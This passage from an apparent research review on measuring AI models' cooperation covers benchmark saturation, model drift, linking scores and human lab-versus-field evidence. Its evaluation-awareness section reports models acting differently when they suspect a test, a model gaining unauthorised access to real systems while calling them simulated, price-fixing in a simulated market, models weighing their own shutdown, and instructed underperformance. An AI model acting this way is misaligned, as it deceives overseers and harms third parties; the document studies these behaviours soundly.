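
*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) also compared model generations but found much less change. It used the method in which models write whole strategies that then compete in simulated evolution. With the standard prompt, cooperative players took over in 49 per cent of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and 2 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 Mini.

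This doesn't contradict Affonso directly, because strategies written to instructions are weak evidence of what a model would choose, and the two studies tested different OpenAI models. The figures for the older models also came from an earlier paper. When Zúñiga Bolívar added random mistakes to the games, cooperative takeovers fell by an average of 6 points for the new Claude and 13 for the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. Zúñiga Bolívar says only rerunning the old model could settle the matter, but declined to rerun it because adding an experiment to settle one result could bias the analysis. Planning the rerun from the start would have avoided that objection.

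### Saturation at both ends

GPT-5 Nano's successor can't score much lower than 1.5 per cent, however selfish it is. This is a case of saturation, in which most models score at the top or bottom of a scale so that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied the problem in 60 language-model benchmarks, mainly tests of ability. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, and computed

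$$S = e^{-R^2}.$$

A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which counts as high saturation, while a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43 per cent among those less than two years old to 55 per cent among those over five, although this trend alone could be due to chance. Keeping the test private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

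Scores on a cooperation scale can saturate at either end, and neither end is a correct answer, whereas a cluster of models at the top of an ability test may mean that they have mastered the task. Saturation occurs at both ends in Affonso's data. All four Sonnet and Opus models cooperated in 100 per cent of first rounds, and both Gemini Pro models cooperated in none of the last rounds. Scores were also near the bottom of the scale in CoopEval's one-shot games, where models almost always defected.

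Suppose that two models each defect in 100 of 100 choices. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero for both, which would wrongly imply that their cooperation rates are known exactly. A better question is how high a model's true rate $p$ could be without making this result very unlikely. The chance of 100 defections in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$, and setting it to 5 per cent gives

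$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

Each model's true rate could therefore be as high as about 3 per cent. One might cooperate once in 1,000 choices and the other once in 50, a 20-fold difference, and the test couldn't show which cooperates more. If the 100 choices came from ten ten-round games, the limit could rise to about 26 per cent, because in the worst case each game counts as only one observation. Likewise, two models with perfect scores could have true rates anywhere from 97 to 100 per cent.

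Collecting more choices lowers the limit slowly, and it takes about 1,000 independent choices to bring it down to 0.3 per cent. It usually takes less work to change the game so that models' choices differ, for example by lowering the reward for defecting or adding rounds. A benchmark with several levels of temptation could distinguish between models for longer, but researchers would have to work out how to compare scores from each new level with the old ones.

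### Five reasons a score can change

A lower score in a later year may mean that developers have trained models to be less cooperative, but four other explanations are possible.

| Cause | Test | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark changed | Run old models on the new version | Old models' scores change too |
| The model behind the name changed | Rerun the same prompts under the same name | The score changes without a new release |
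| The model trained on the test | Compare old published items with new private ones | The change appears mainly on the old items |
| The model reads the instructions differently | State the goal explicitly, in several ways | The gap between models shrinks |
| The model's disposition changed | Rule out the other four | The gap remains |

Affonso's series avoids the first problem because every model played the same games. It doesn't resolve the others, especially differences in how models interpret the instructions. When a prompt states no goal, one model may treat the game as a matter of getting on with a partner, and another as a problem in game theory. GPT-5 Nano used the word "optimal" 3.1 times per 1,000 words of reasoning and "fairness" 0.2 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them 1.2 and 4.7 times. These counts could reflect different values, or they could mean that GPT-5 Nano, a small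 model, treated the game as an exam question. If GPT-5 Nano cooperated readily when instructed to look after a long-term partnership, its score of 1.5 per cent would be a poor guide to how it would behave as a purchasing agent.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much revising a benchmark can change scores. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some existing ones, and switched to new testing software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for this measure to double fell from 165 to 131 days.

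METR could trace most of the change to the tasks because it ran some models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. On the new task set, three models got almost the same results with both. If a cooperation benchmark replaced its games and its software at once, without such a check, researchers couldn't tell how much each had affected the scores.

Users may not notice when a provider changes a model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift" the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance its safety filters or default settings. In "product drift" the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases, according to the paper, an auditor would use the same model name and see nothing in the response to reveal the change. It gives the example of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose answers to mathematics, coding and sensitive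 questions changed greatly between March and June 2023.

*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a partial check on whether a service is running the model it names. It sends the service 200 requests and measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from that model. In 13 of 16 tests, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting that another model had written a tenth of the answers. The auditor needs a copy of the genuine model, which rules out most commercial ones. The method also looks for the substitution of one model for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which a provider keeps a dated model's name and considers it the same model, but no longer runs it in the configuration that was evaluated. For a closed model, the simplest safeguard is to save a small set of games and rerun it regularly.

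### Linking old scores to new ones

When a benchmark has to change, researchers can link scores from the old and new versions by running the same models on both. School examiners do something similar by giving the same pupils two forms of a test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The method suits them well because a stored model, unlike a pupil, does not change between tests.

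Suppose that an anchor model cooperates 50 per cent of the time on the old version and 40 per cent on the new one, and that a newly released model scores 3 per cent on the new version. Adding back the 10 points gives the new model an estimated 13 per cent on the old version. But the revision can also be described as a change in the odds of cooperating, which fell from 1 to two-thirds for the anchor. Reversing that change for the new model gives

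$$\frac{0.03}{0.97}\times 1.5 \approx 0.046,$$

or a cooperation rate of about 4.4 per cent. The two estimates differ threefold, and a single anchor can't show which is right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a scale based on odds to join 38 benchmarks and 179 models, many of which had never taken the same tests. Their formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

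where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. For cooperation, $C_m$ would stand for cooperativeness and $D_b$ for the temptation to defect. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a small change in $C_m$ moves a score of 50 per cent about 17 times as far as a score of 1.5 per cent. A drop from 50 to 40 per cent and a drop from 1.5 to 1 per cent are therefore about equally large on this scale.

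The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues accept that this isn't strictly true even for capability, though the formula still predicts capability scores fairly well. The assumption is much less accurate for cooperation, because models rank differently from one game to another. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which also puts benchmarks on a common scale, has an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. Cooperation scores would need a similar correction, or separate scales for different kinds of game.

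Linking also takes more models than most cooperation studies have. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new estimates for seven models on a logarithmic scale. If the revision had changed all estimates by the same proportion, the slope relating them would be 1. It was 1.21, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the revision had probably stretched the gaps between weak and strong models. With seven models, the comparison could reliably detect only a departure of about 25 per cent or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models measured on both versions. Affonso's 25 models would be about enough if all of them could still be run.

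The choice of anchors also matters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined tests that rank models by comparing their answers with those of one anchor. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so two-thirds of the comparisons with it did not help rank the others. GPT-5 Nano would be an equally poor anchor for cooperation, because it would score close to zero on almost any version. GPT-4o Mini would be a better anchor, because its score of 50 per cent could rise or fall from one version to another.

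Benchmark designers can also keep old items when they add new ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a fixed set of questions of known difficulty and places new questions on the same scale. The method becomes imprecise for models stronger or weaker than all those used to set the scale, and it then has to generate harder or easier questions. Old games would have the same problem once every new model defected in them, and by then models may also have trained on them. Fixed opponents such as tit-for-tat are easier to preserve because they need only a few lines of code, which will play the same way in any year.

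Anchor models are the hardest part to keep. Google turns a model off completely once it reaches its shutdown date, according to the company's *Gemini deprecations* page. The page listed Gemini 2.0 Flash, the starting point of the rise that Affonso found, for shutdown in February 2026 at the earliest. AI Tools History Archive's *Google Gemini 2.0 Flash models* gives the date as 1 June 2026. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because researchers can store the files and the software that runs them. A panel of open-weight models with scores spread across the scale could track changes in the benchmark even if the closed models of the same period had disappeared.

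## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Even a benchmark that never changed would differ from real use, because the model may be able to tell it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. A payoff table is an obvious clue, since people rarely give a chatbot a list of points and ask it to pick J or F except as a test. A model can recognise that it is being tested without recognising which game it is playing.

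A model that classifies a prompt as a test may give the answer it predicts the tester wants. In a safety test, that is usually the well-behaved answer. In a social dilemma, that answer could be to cooperate or to free-ride, since GT-HarmBench rewards cooperation and GAMA-Bench rewards free-riding. Detecting a test could therefore raise or lower a model's cooperation score.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, and can say so without acting on it. Only acting on it changes a score. Suppose that a model cooperates at rate $a$ when it takes a situation for a test and at rate $b$ when it takes it for real. Suppose also that it takes a share $r_T$ of test prompts, and a share $r_D$ of real situations, for tests. If the two settings are otherwise alike, then

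$$\text{score} - \text{rate in deployment} = (r_T - r_D)(a - b).$$

Suppose a model thinks it is being tested in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real uses. It cooperates 40 per cent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 60 per cent when it doesn't. It would then cooperate in 42 per cent of tests and 58 per cent of real uses, so its test score would be 16 points too low. If it cooperated equally often whether or not it thought it was being tested, the gap would be zero, however well it recognised tests. Researchers have studied whether models recognise tests far more than they have studied how much this changes cooperation.

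### How well can models tell?

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this and showed that leading models can tell test transcripts from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that models' judgements of how authentic a scenario looked correlated strongly with people's. Clues that a scenario was a test included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

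Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it is being tested itself suggests a test. They instead used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers collect pairs of short texts, one pointing to a test and the other to real use. They record the numbers the model computes at one of its layers for each text, then subtract the real-use average from the test average. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Projecting a new prompt's activity onto that direction gives a score for how test-like the prompt is.

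The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose three test prompts score 9, 6 and 4, and two real prompts score 5 and 2. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

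Nguyen and colleagues' best general-purpose probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.816, against 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, it classified 37, 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the prompts in the four sets as test-like. It also gave test-like scores to some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, and it might well do the same for prompts that contain a payoff table.

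Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended the method to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" in one and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. They tested the probes on 100 real requests to ChatGPT and 100 items from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

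An AUROC of 0.7 is modest. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold sorts only about 64 per cent of prompts correctly. The figure also comes from each model's best layer, and at several layers of the Olmo models the probe did worse than chance. The probe may also be detecting differences in topic, style or length between benchmark items and real requests, although matching the pairs makes this less likely. Most importantly for a cooperation score, a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's choices.

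### How often do they say so?

Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 replies from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9 per cent of every model's replies scored 0. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when the probe rated a prompt as more test-like, with correlations below 0.19 in absolute value. The correlations were probably weak partly because nearly all the grades were 0 and every prompt came from the same benchmark.

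The researchers steered the models by adding the probe's direction to each model's activity as it wrote. Steering raised the average grade by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models, while a fourth gave erratic results and some empty replies. Internal recognition can therefore affect what a model says, but this experiment did not measure any other behaviour.

For the system cards that accompany new models, developers typically have another model search the new model's reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model said too often that it suspected a test.

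*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports rates for three current models in a cooperation task. In a simulated economy, each model had to pay 10 credits per round or be shut down, and chose how to divide paid work with another model. In one example, a model with 9 credits could earn 1 more and survive, or earn nothing, be shut down and let the other model earn 100.

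Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 referred to a test, simulation or artificial scenario in 19 per cent of its responses, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4 per cent. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the rates rose only to 46 and 29 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Perrault and Wilder rightly treat these rates as a minimum estimate of awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For closed models, they also saw only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such remarks.

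### Does suspicion change what models do?

Most of the evidence comes from safety tests, and the results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of steering test awareness varied by model.

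Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had opposite scores in CoopEval and Affonso's games, seems to behave differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic steered it away from saying that it was being tested, it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to encourage misbehavior. Its conduct in those tests may therefore overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. It is unknown whether its cooperation scores have the same problem.

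Telling models that they are being tested can change their behavior substantially. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers in a donation task. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. The paper infers that hidden awareness of being tested had not caused the original bias, since a model that already knew would not have reacted to the note.

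The formula above implies that a note the model fully believes changes its behaviour by $(1 - r_T)(a - b)$, because the note raises recognition from $r_T$ to 1. A large effect means that the model did not already take every prompt for a test and that it behaves differently when it does. If the note has no effect, the model may behave the same either way, or it may already have recognised every prompt as a test. The note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which could work as a request to be careful.

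### The effect on cooperation

Researchers have hardly measured how models' cooperation changes when they believe a game is a test. In the closest experiment, Perrault and Wilder compared the ordinary version of their economy with one announced as an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 were much less cooperative in the announced version. In the ordinary version, GPT-5.6 Sol had valued credits for a continuation of itself, or for a model with similar goals, as highly as its own.

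Claude Fable 5.1 had given nearly every other model's credits the same weight as its own, but now it favoured copies of itself over unrelated models. It also became more likely to let those copies, or a model with similar goals, shut down in exchange for credits.

These results don't isolate the effect of telling models they are being tested. The announcement also told the models that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. In CoopEval's one-shot games, models told to maximise points defected almost every time, so the stated goal alone could explain why two models became more selfish. The comparison also lacks a realistic condition, because the researchers describe even the ordinary version as "very clearly simulated".

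It is easier to vary whether other players can see a model's choice than whether the model can tell it is being tested. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In half the trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half it said the choice was anonymous. Visibility raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the reasoning models and 3.9 points in the others. With 1,000 trials per group, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Even the larger one shows only that models respond to being told that future opponents will see their choice, because the anonymous trials were also tests.

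The stakes described in a prompt also affect models' choices, at least when those choices involve risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They then told the models that the final number of tokens would determine something of value, such as extra computing power for an AI or money for a person. Eight models changed their choices, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were towards the sure amount. For example, when each token was worth $10 to a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a sure amount 0.67 tokens lower than before.

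Mikaelson and colleagues studied gambles rather than cooperation, and they take no position on whether any model treated the stakes as real. Greater caution could reduce cooperation in a stag hunt, but that is a guess. GT-HarmBench's stories raised cooperation, perhaps partly because they made models less likely to suspect a test, but the stories changed too many other things to isolate that effect.

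### Mistaking real situations for tests

Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

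Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first accepted this as the explanation for the model's behavior, but now says it inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the episode with clearer evidence that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The stated belief may therefore have been more of a justification for the behavior than a cause of it.

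The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth made different mistakes. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the exercise's scope.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A simulation can't directly show how often a model would mistake a real system for a simulation.

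*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns a separate incident in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model's awareness that its surroundings are simulated and its awareness that someone is assessing its alignment. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it detects a simulation, because nobody can be hurt, but may behave better if it detects an alignment assessment. In that investigation's simulated environments, every model except GPT-6 Astra described the services it reached as real more often than as simulated.

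*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 in a simulated market, where it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It often excused such conduct by saying that no real person would suffer. Price-fixing is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense, so a benchmark that counted only dealings between sellers would give this a high cooperation score.

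A purchasing agent that mistook its real suppliers for simulations would have a high $r_D$. The formula implies that its game score would then be closer to its conduct at work, because it would treat suppliers as it treats test opponents, even if that meant treating them badly.

### What experiment would settle it?

Test awareness affects a cooperation score only if it changes the model's choices. Neither a probe with a high AUROC nor a high rate of voiced suspicion is therefore enough to discredit a benchmark. But nobody has shown that cooperation stays the same when models suspect a test. Perrault and Wilder add that models constantly infer what people expect of them, in real use as well as in tests. That makes the inference part of their normal behaviour, but models may infer different expectations from a payoff table than from a supplier's email.

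The missing experiment would separate the test label from the stated goal. Researchers could take decisions from a purchasing agent's real records and have the model make each one again in a closed copy of the situation, under four versions of the prompt:

| | No added goal | Told to maximise its own gains |
|---|---|---|
| **No label** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Told that this is a test** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

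The difference between versions 1 and 3 would show the effect of the label alone. The records need to be realistic because, if a model already treats every payoff table as a test, the label adds no information, and a null result would not show that recognising a test has no effect. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80 per cent probability takes about 390 independent decisions per version when cooperation is near 50 per cent.

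Separate copies of the model should also judge whether each version is a test, so that the researchers know how far the label changed recognition. If it raised recognition from 20 to 70 per cent and lowered cooperation by 10 points, then fully taking a situation for a test would lower cooperation by

$$\frac{10}{0.7 - 0.2} = 20 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes that the label affects choices only through recognition. Researchers could partly check this by steering the model's activity along the probe's direction and counting cooperative choices instead of remarks about tests. Steering along random directions with the same strength would serve as a control. However, steering may be a weak tool. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to underperform on a knowledge test, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while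 a sentence suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83 per cent.

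## Do economic games predict how people cooperate outside the laboratory?

People in experiments also know that someone is watching them. Economists have argued for about twenty years over whether this and other features of the laboratory make games a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. They have better evidence than anyone has for AI models, because some of them have compared people's choices in games with the same people's behaviour in ordinary life. A person's choices in a game only weakly predict what that person does on one later occasion, but they predict average behaviour over many occasions better.

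### The case against the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, start from a simple model of choice. Person $i$ takes an action $a$ and gets

$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v).$$

$W$ is the value of the money gained and depends on the stakes, $v$. $M$ is how morally good or bad the choice feels, which depends on $v$, the social norm, $n$, and how closely others scrutinise the choice, $s$. Suppose a person can gain $5 by treating a partner unfairly. If this feels as bad as losing $3 in private but as bad as losing $7 in front of an experimenter, the person will be unfair in private and fair in the laboratory. The experimenter would then record a concern for others that is much weaker when nobody is watching.

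Their best example comes from List's work with sports-card dealers. In a gift exchange game, a buyer offers a price, and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods and doesn't have to reward a generous offer. Experienced dealers did reward generous buyers in the laboratory, even when the goods were real baseball cards. List then had buyers make similar offers at a card show, where dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. Dealers there supplied high quality when their reputation was at stake, but a higher price bought hardly any extra quality if the dealer thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to come back.

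Other evidence on scrutiny is less consistent. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. In one experiment, 46 per cent of players gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16 per cent did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

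Low stakes may also make people look more generous than they are. When one team raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40 to 20 per cent. In dollars, it rose from $4 to $20, so whether people became less generous depends on whether generosity is measured by share or by amount. Another team found no visible change between $10 and $40.

People who volunteer for experiments may be unusually cooperative, which would make their behavior a poor guide to how others cooperate. Some of List's dealers declined to come to the laboratory and later took part in the card-show experiment without knowing it. They treated buyers worse than the volunteers did, but there were too few of them for a reliable comparison. In a set of dictator games, by contrast, students who played during class gave more than students who had volunteered.

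The last obstacle is context. This includes the game's name, as the Wall Street and Community Game experiment showed, and whatever the game reminds players of, which an experimenter can't control even by controlling the instructions. Researchers ran almost identical games in 15 small-scale societies and got very different results. The Orma gave generously in a public goods game, which they recognised as similar to the *harambee*, a local collection for building a school or a road.

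### Camerer's reply

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) discusses a published reply by the economist Colin Camerer. Camerer distinguishes a scientific view, in which experiments are used to find general principles, from a policy view, in which they are used to forecast behaviour in a particular place. On the scientific view, an experiment isn't meant to predict behaviour in any particular market, so failing to do so doesn't count against it.

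Camerer also argues that almost none of the obstacles are inherent to laboratories. Researchers can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or describe a realistic situation, though they can't easily avoid openly observing the participants. He says there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behaviour in it. Field studies don't automatically generalise either, which may be the strongest point against the critics. A card show is no more typical of markets in general than a laboratory is. Camerer found that estimates of people's aversion to losses and their preference for immediate rewards differed about as much between two laboratory studies, or between two field studies, as between laboratory and field.

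Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answer that selection bias is hard to remove through experimental design, because a study that recruits volunteers only measures people who volunteer. A natural field experiment avoids this problem by observing people in their ordinary activities who don't know they are being studied.

Camerer's distinction doesn't help much with cooperation scores for AI models. A researcher who uses the prisoner's dilemma to study how models respond to incentives can take the scientific view. But a company that chooses a purchasing agent by its score wants to know how the agent will behave in real use, so it needs evidence that the score predicts that behavior.

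The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Kessler and Vesterlund point out that Levitt and List mainly doubt that the *size* of laboratory effects carries over, and accept that the *direction* probably will. The outcome can be written as $Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$, where $X_1$ is what the experimenter changes and the rest are background conditions. For the size of an effect to carry over, $Y$ must be linear in $X_1$, and the effect of $X_1$ must not depend on the other conditions. For the direction to carry over, $Y$ need only always rise or always fall as $X_1$ increases, with no difference in background conditions reversing this.

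That is a much weaker requirement, but laboratory results can still fail to meet it. In laboratory experiments, charity auctions in which every bidder pays, including the losers, raised more money than other ways of collecting it. In the field, they raised less, because people who disliked the rules didn't bid, an option the laboratory versions hadn't given them. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the difference to a poor model of the auction, not to laboratory experiments in general. That is a reasonable scientific explanation, but a charity that had relied on the laboratory result would still have lost money. The same thing could happen with AI agents, because a purchasing agent can often drop a supplier, while a player in a standard prisoner's dilemma can't leave.

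### The same people in both settings

The card-show experiment compares averages, so it is evidence about how much people cooperate overall, but it doesn't show whether the most generous players are also the most generous people outside the laboratory. To find that out, researchers need to observe the same individuals in both settings. This is the human equivalent of checking whether models rank the same way on a benchmark and in real use.

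Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez tested whether economic games predict behaviour outside the laboratory in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019). An earlier version of the paper (2015) describes three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven one-shot games for real money, including dictator, trust and public goods games. In the third, they did an unrelated task, and on their way out they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

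None of the games significantly explained the behaviour in the staged situations or the self-reports. *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.03 between games and field behaviour in this experiment. Each participant faced only one of the five situations, so every comparison used only part of the sample and could have missed a modest link.

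Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also combined the results of earlier studies. The average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field was 0.14, and 39.7 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant. If both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.14 means that two randomly chosen people rank in the same order in the game and in the field about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

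If games and field behaviour were unrelated, only about 5 per cent of the correlations should have been significant. The much higher share suggests that some of the links are real, but journals' and researchers' preference for positive results may have inflated it. Failed predictions are also easy to explain away because nobody has settled which field behaviour each game should predict. Researchers have compared games with shrimp fishing, beer drinking and the registration of library books, among other things.

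In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) examined which real settings researchers who use the games expect them to resemble. They found 52 suitable papers in the five leading economics journals, and 34 of these named at least one such setting.

| Setting | All games (34 papers) | Public goods game (9) | Trust game (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
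| Social and household interactions | 32% | 22% | 38% |
| Political and social issues | 26% | 0% | 38% |
| Design of pay and penalty schemes | 24% | 33% | 13% |
| Charity | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Labour relations | 18% | 0% | 38% |
| Group and team dynamics | 9% | 33% | 0% |

Each game has only eight or nine papers, so a single paper changes a figure by more than 10 percentage points. A wider literature search and a survey of experimental economists pointed to similar settings overall. The list records what experts expect the games to predict, not what studies have shown they predict, and it leaves out the prisoner's dilemma. It is still useful because a researcher who chooses a setting from it in advance can't choose one later to get a more flattering result. Nobody has published an equivalent list for tests of AI models.

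### How much could noise explain?

A correlation of 0.14 doesn't have to mean that games and real behaviour have little in common. Both measurements contain noise. Whether someone gives to a collector in the street depends on generosity, but also on whether they are late, in a bad mood or short of change. Noise of this kind adds to the spread of both measures without adding to what they share, so it lowers the correlation:

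$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of game} \times \text{reliability of field measure}}.$$

This is the attenuation formula. Suppose that the true correlation between people's cooperativeness in games and in life is 0.5, that a single game has a reliability of 0.5, and that a single act in the field has a reliability of 0.16. Then

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.16} \approx 0.14,$$

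exactly the average that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez found. A fairly strong link could therefore look like a very weak one.

The match isn't proof, because the formula has three unknowns and one observed number. A true correlation of 0.2 with two reliabilities of 0.7 also gives 0.14, as does a true correlation of 0.14 with perfect measurement. A researcher who sees each person only once in the street can't estimate the reliability of that observation, and could assume one low enough to explain away the game's weak correlation with behavior.

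Repeated measurement can help to separate these explanations. If one observation has reliability $\rho$, the earlier formula for averaging over prompt wordings gives the average of $k$ observations a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to an average of seven game sessions and 14 days of behaviour, treating each day as one observation.

| True correlation | Reliability of game, of field measure | One game, one day | Seven games, 14 days |
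|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.14 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Averaging should raise the correlation a lot if noise is the main problem, but should make little difference if the games measure something different from everyday cooperation.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) ran this kind of test in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They had people reconstruct each day's helpful and generous acts for 14 days and play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated only weakly with single acts, but predicted behavior much better when the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds of play. Statistical methods that allow for measurement error improved the prediction further. These results fit the first row of the table better than the other two. However, people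 reported their own good deeds, and averaging won't remove the bias if someone habitually remembers being kinder than they were.

Safra and colleagues found more mixed results for trust. In ten planned sessions over three weeks, 275 people rated how much they wanted to play each of 16 trust games. Their ratings were unstable from session to session, but their answers to a questionnaire about trusting others were stable. As expected, people's average ratings over all sessions were related to their questionnaire answers. Their ratings in the first session alone were also related to those answers, although the researchers had expected one session to be a poor guide. This may be because a single session's average already combined 16 ratings.

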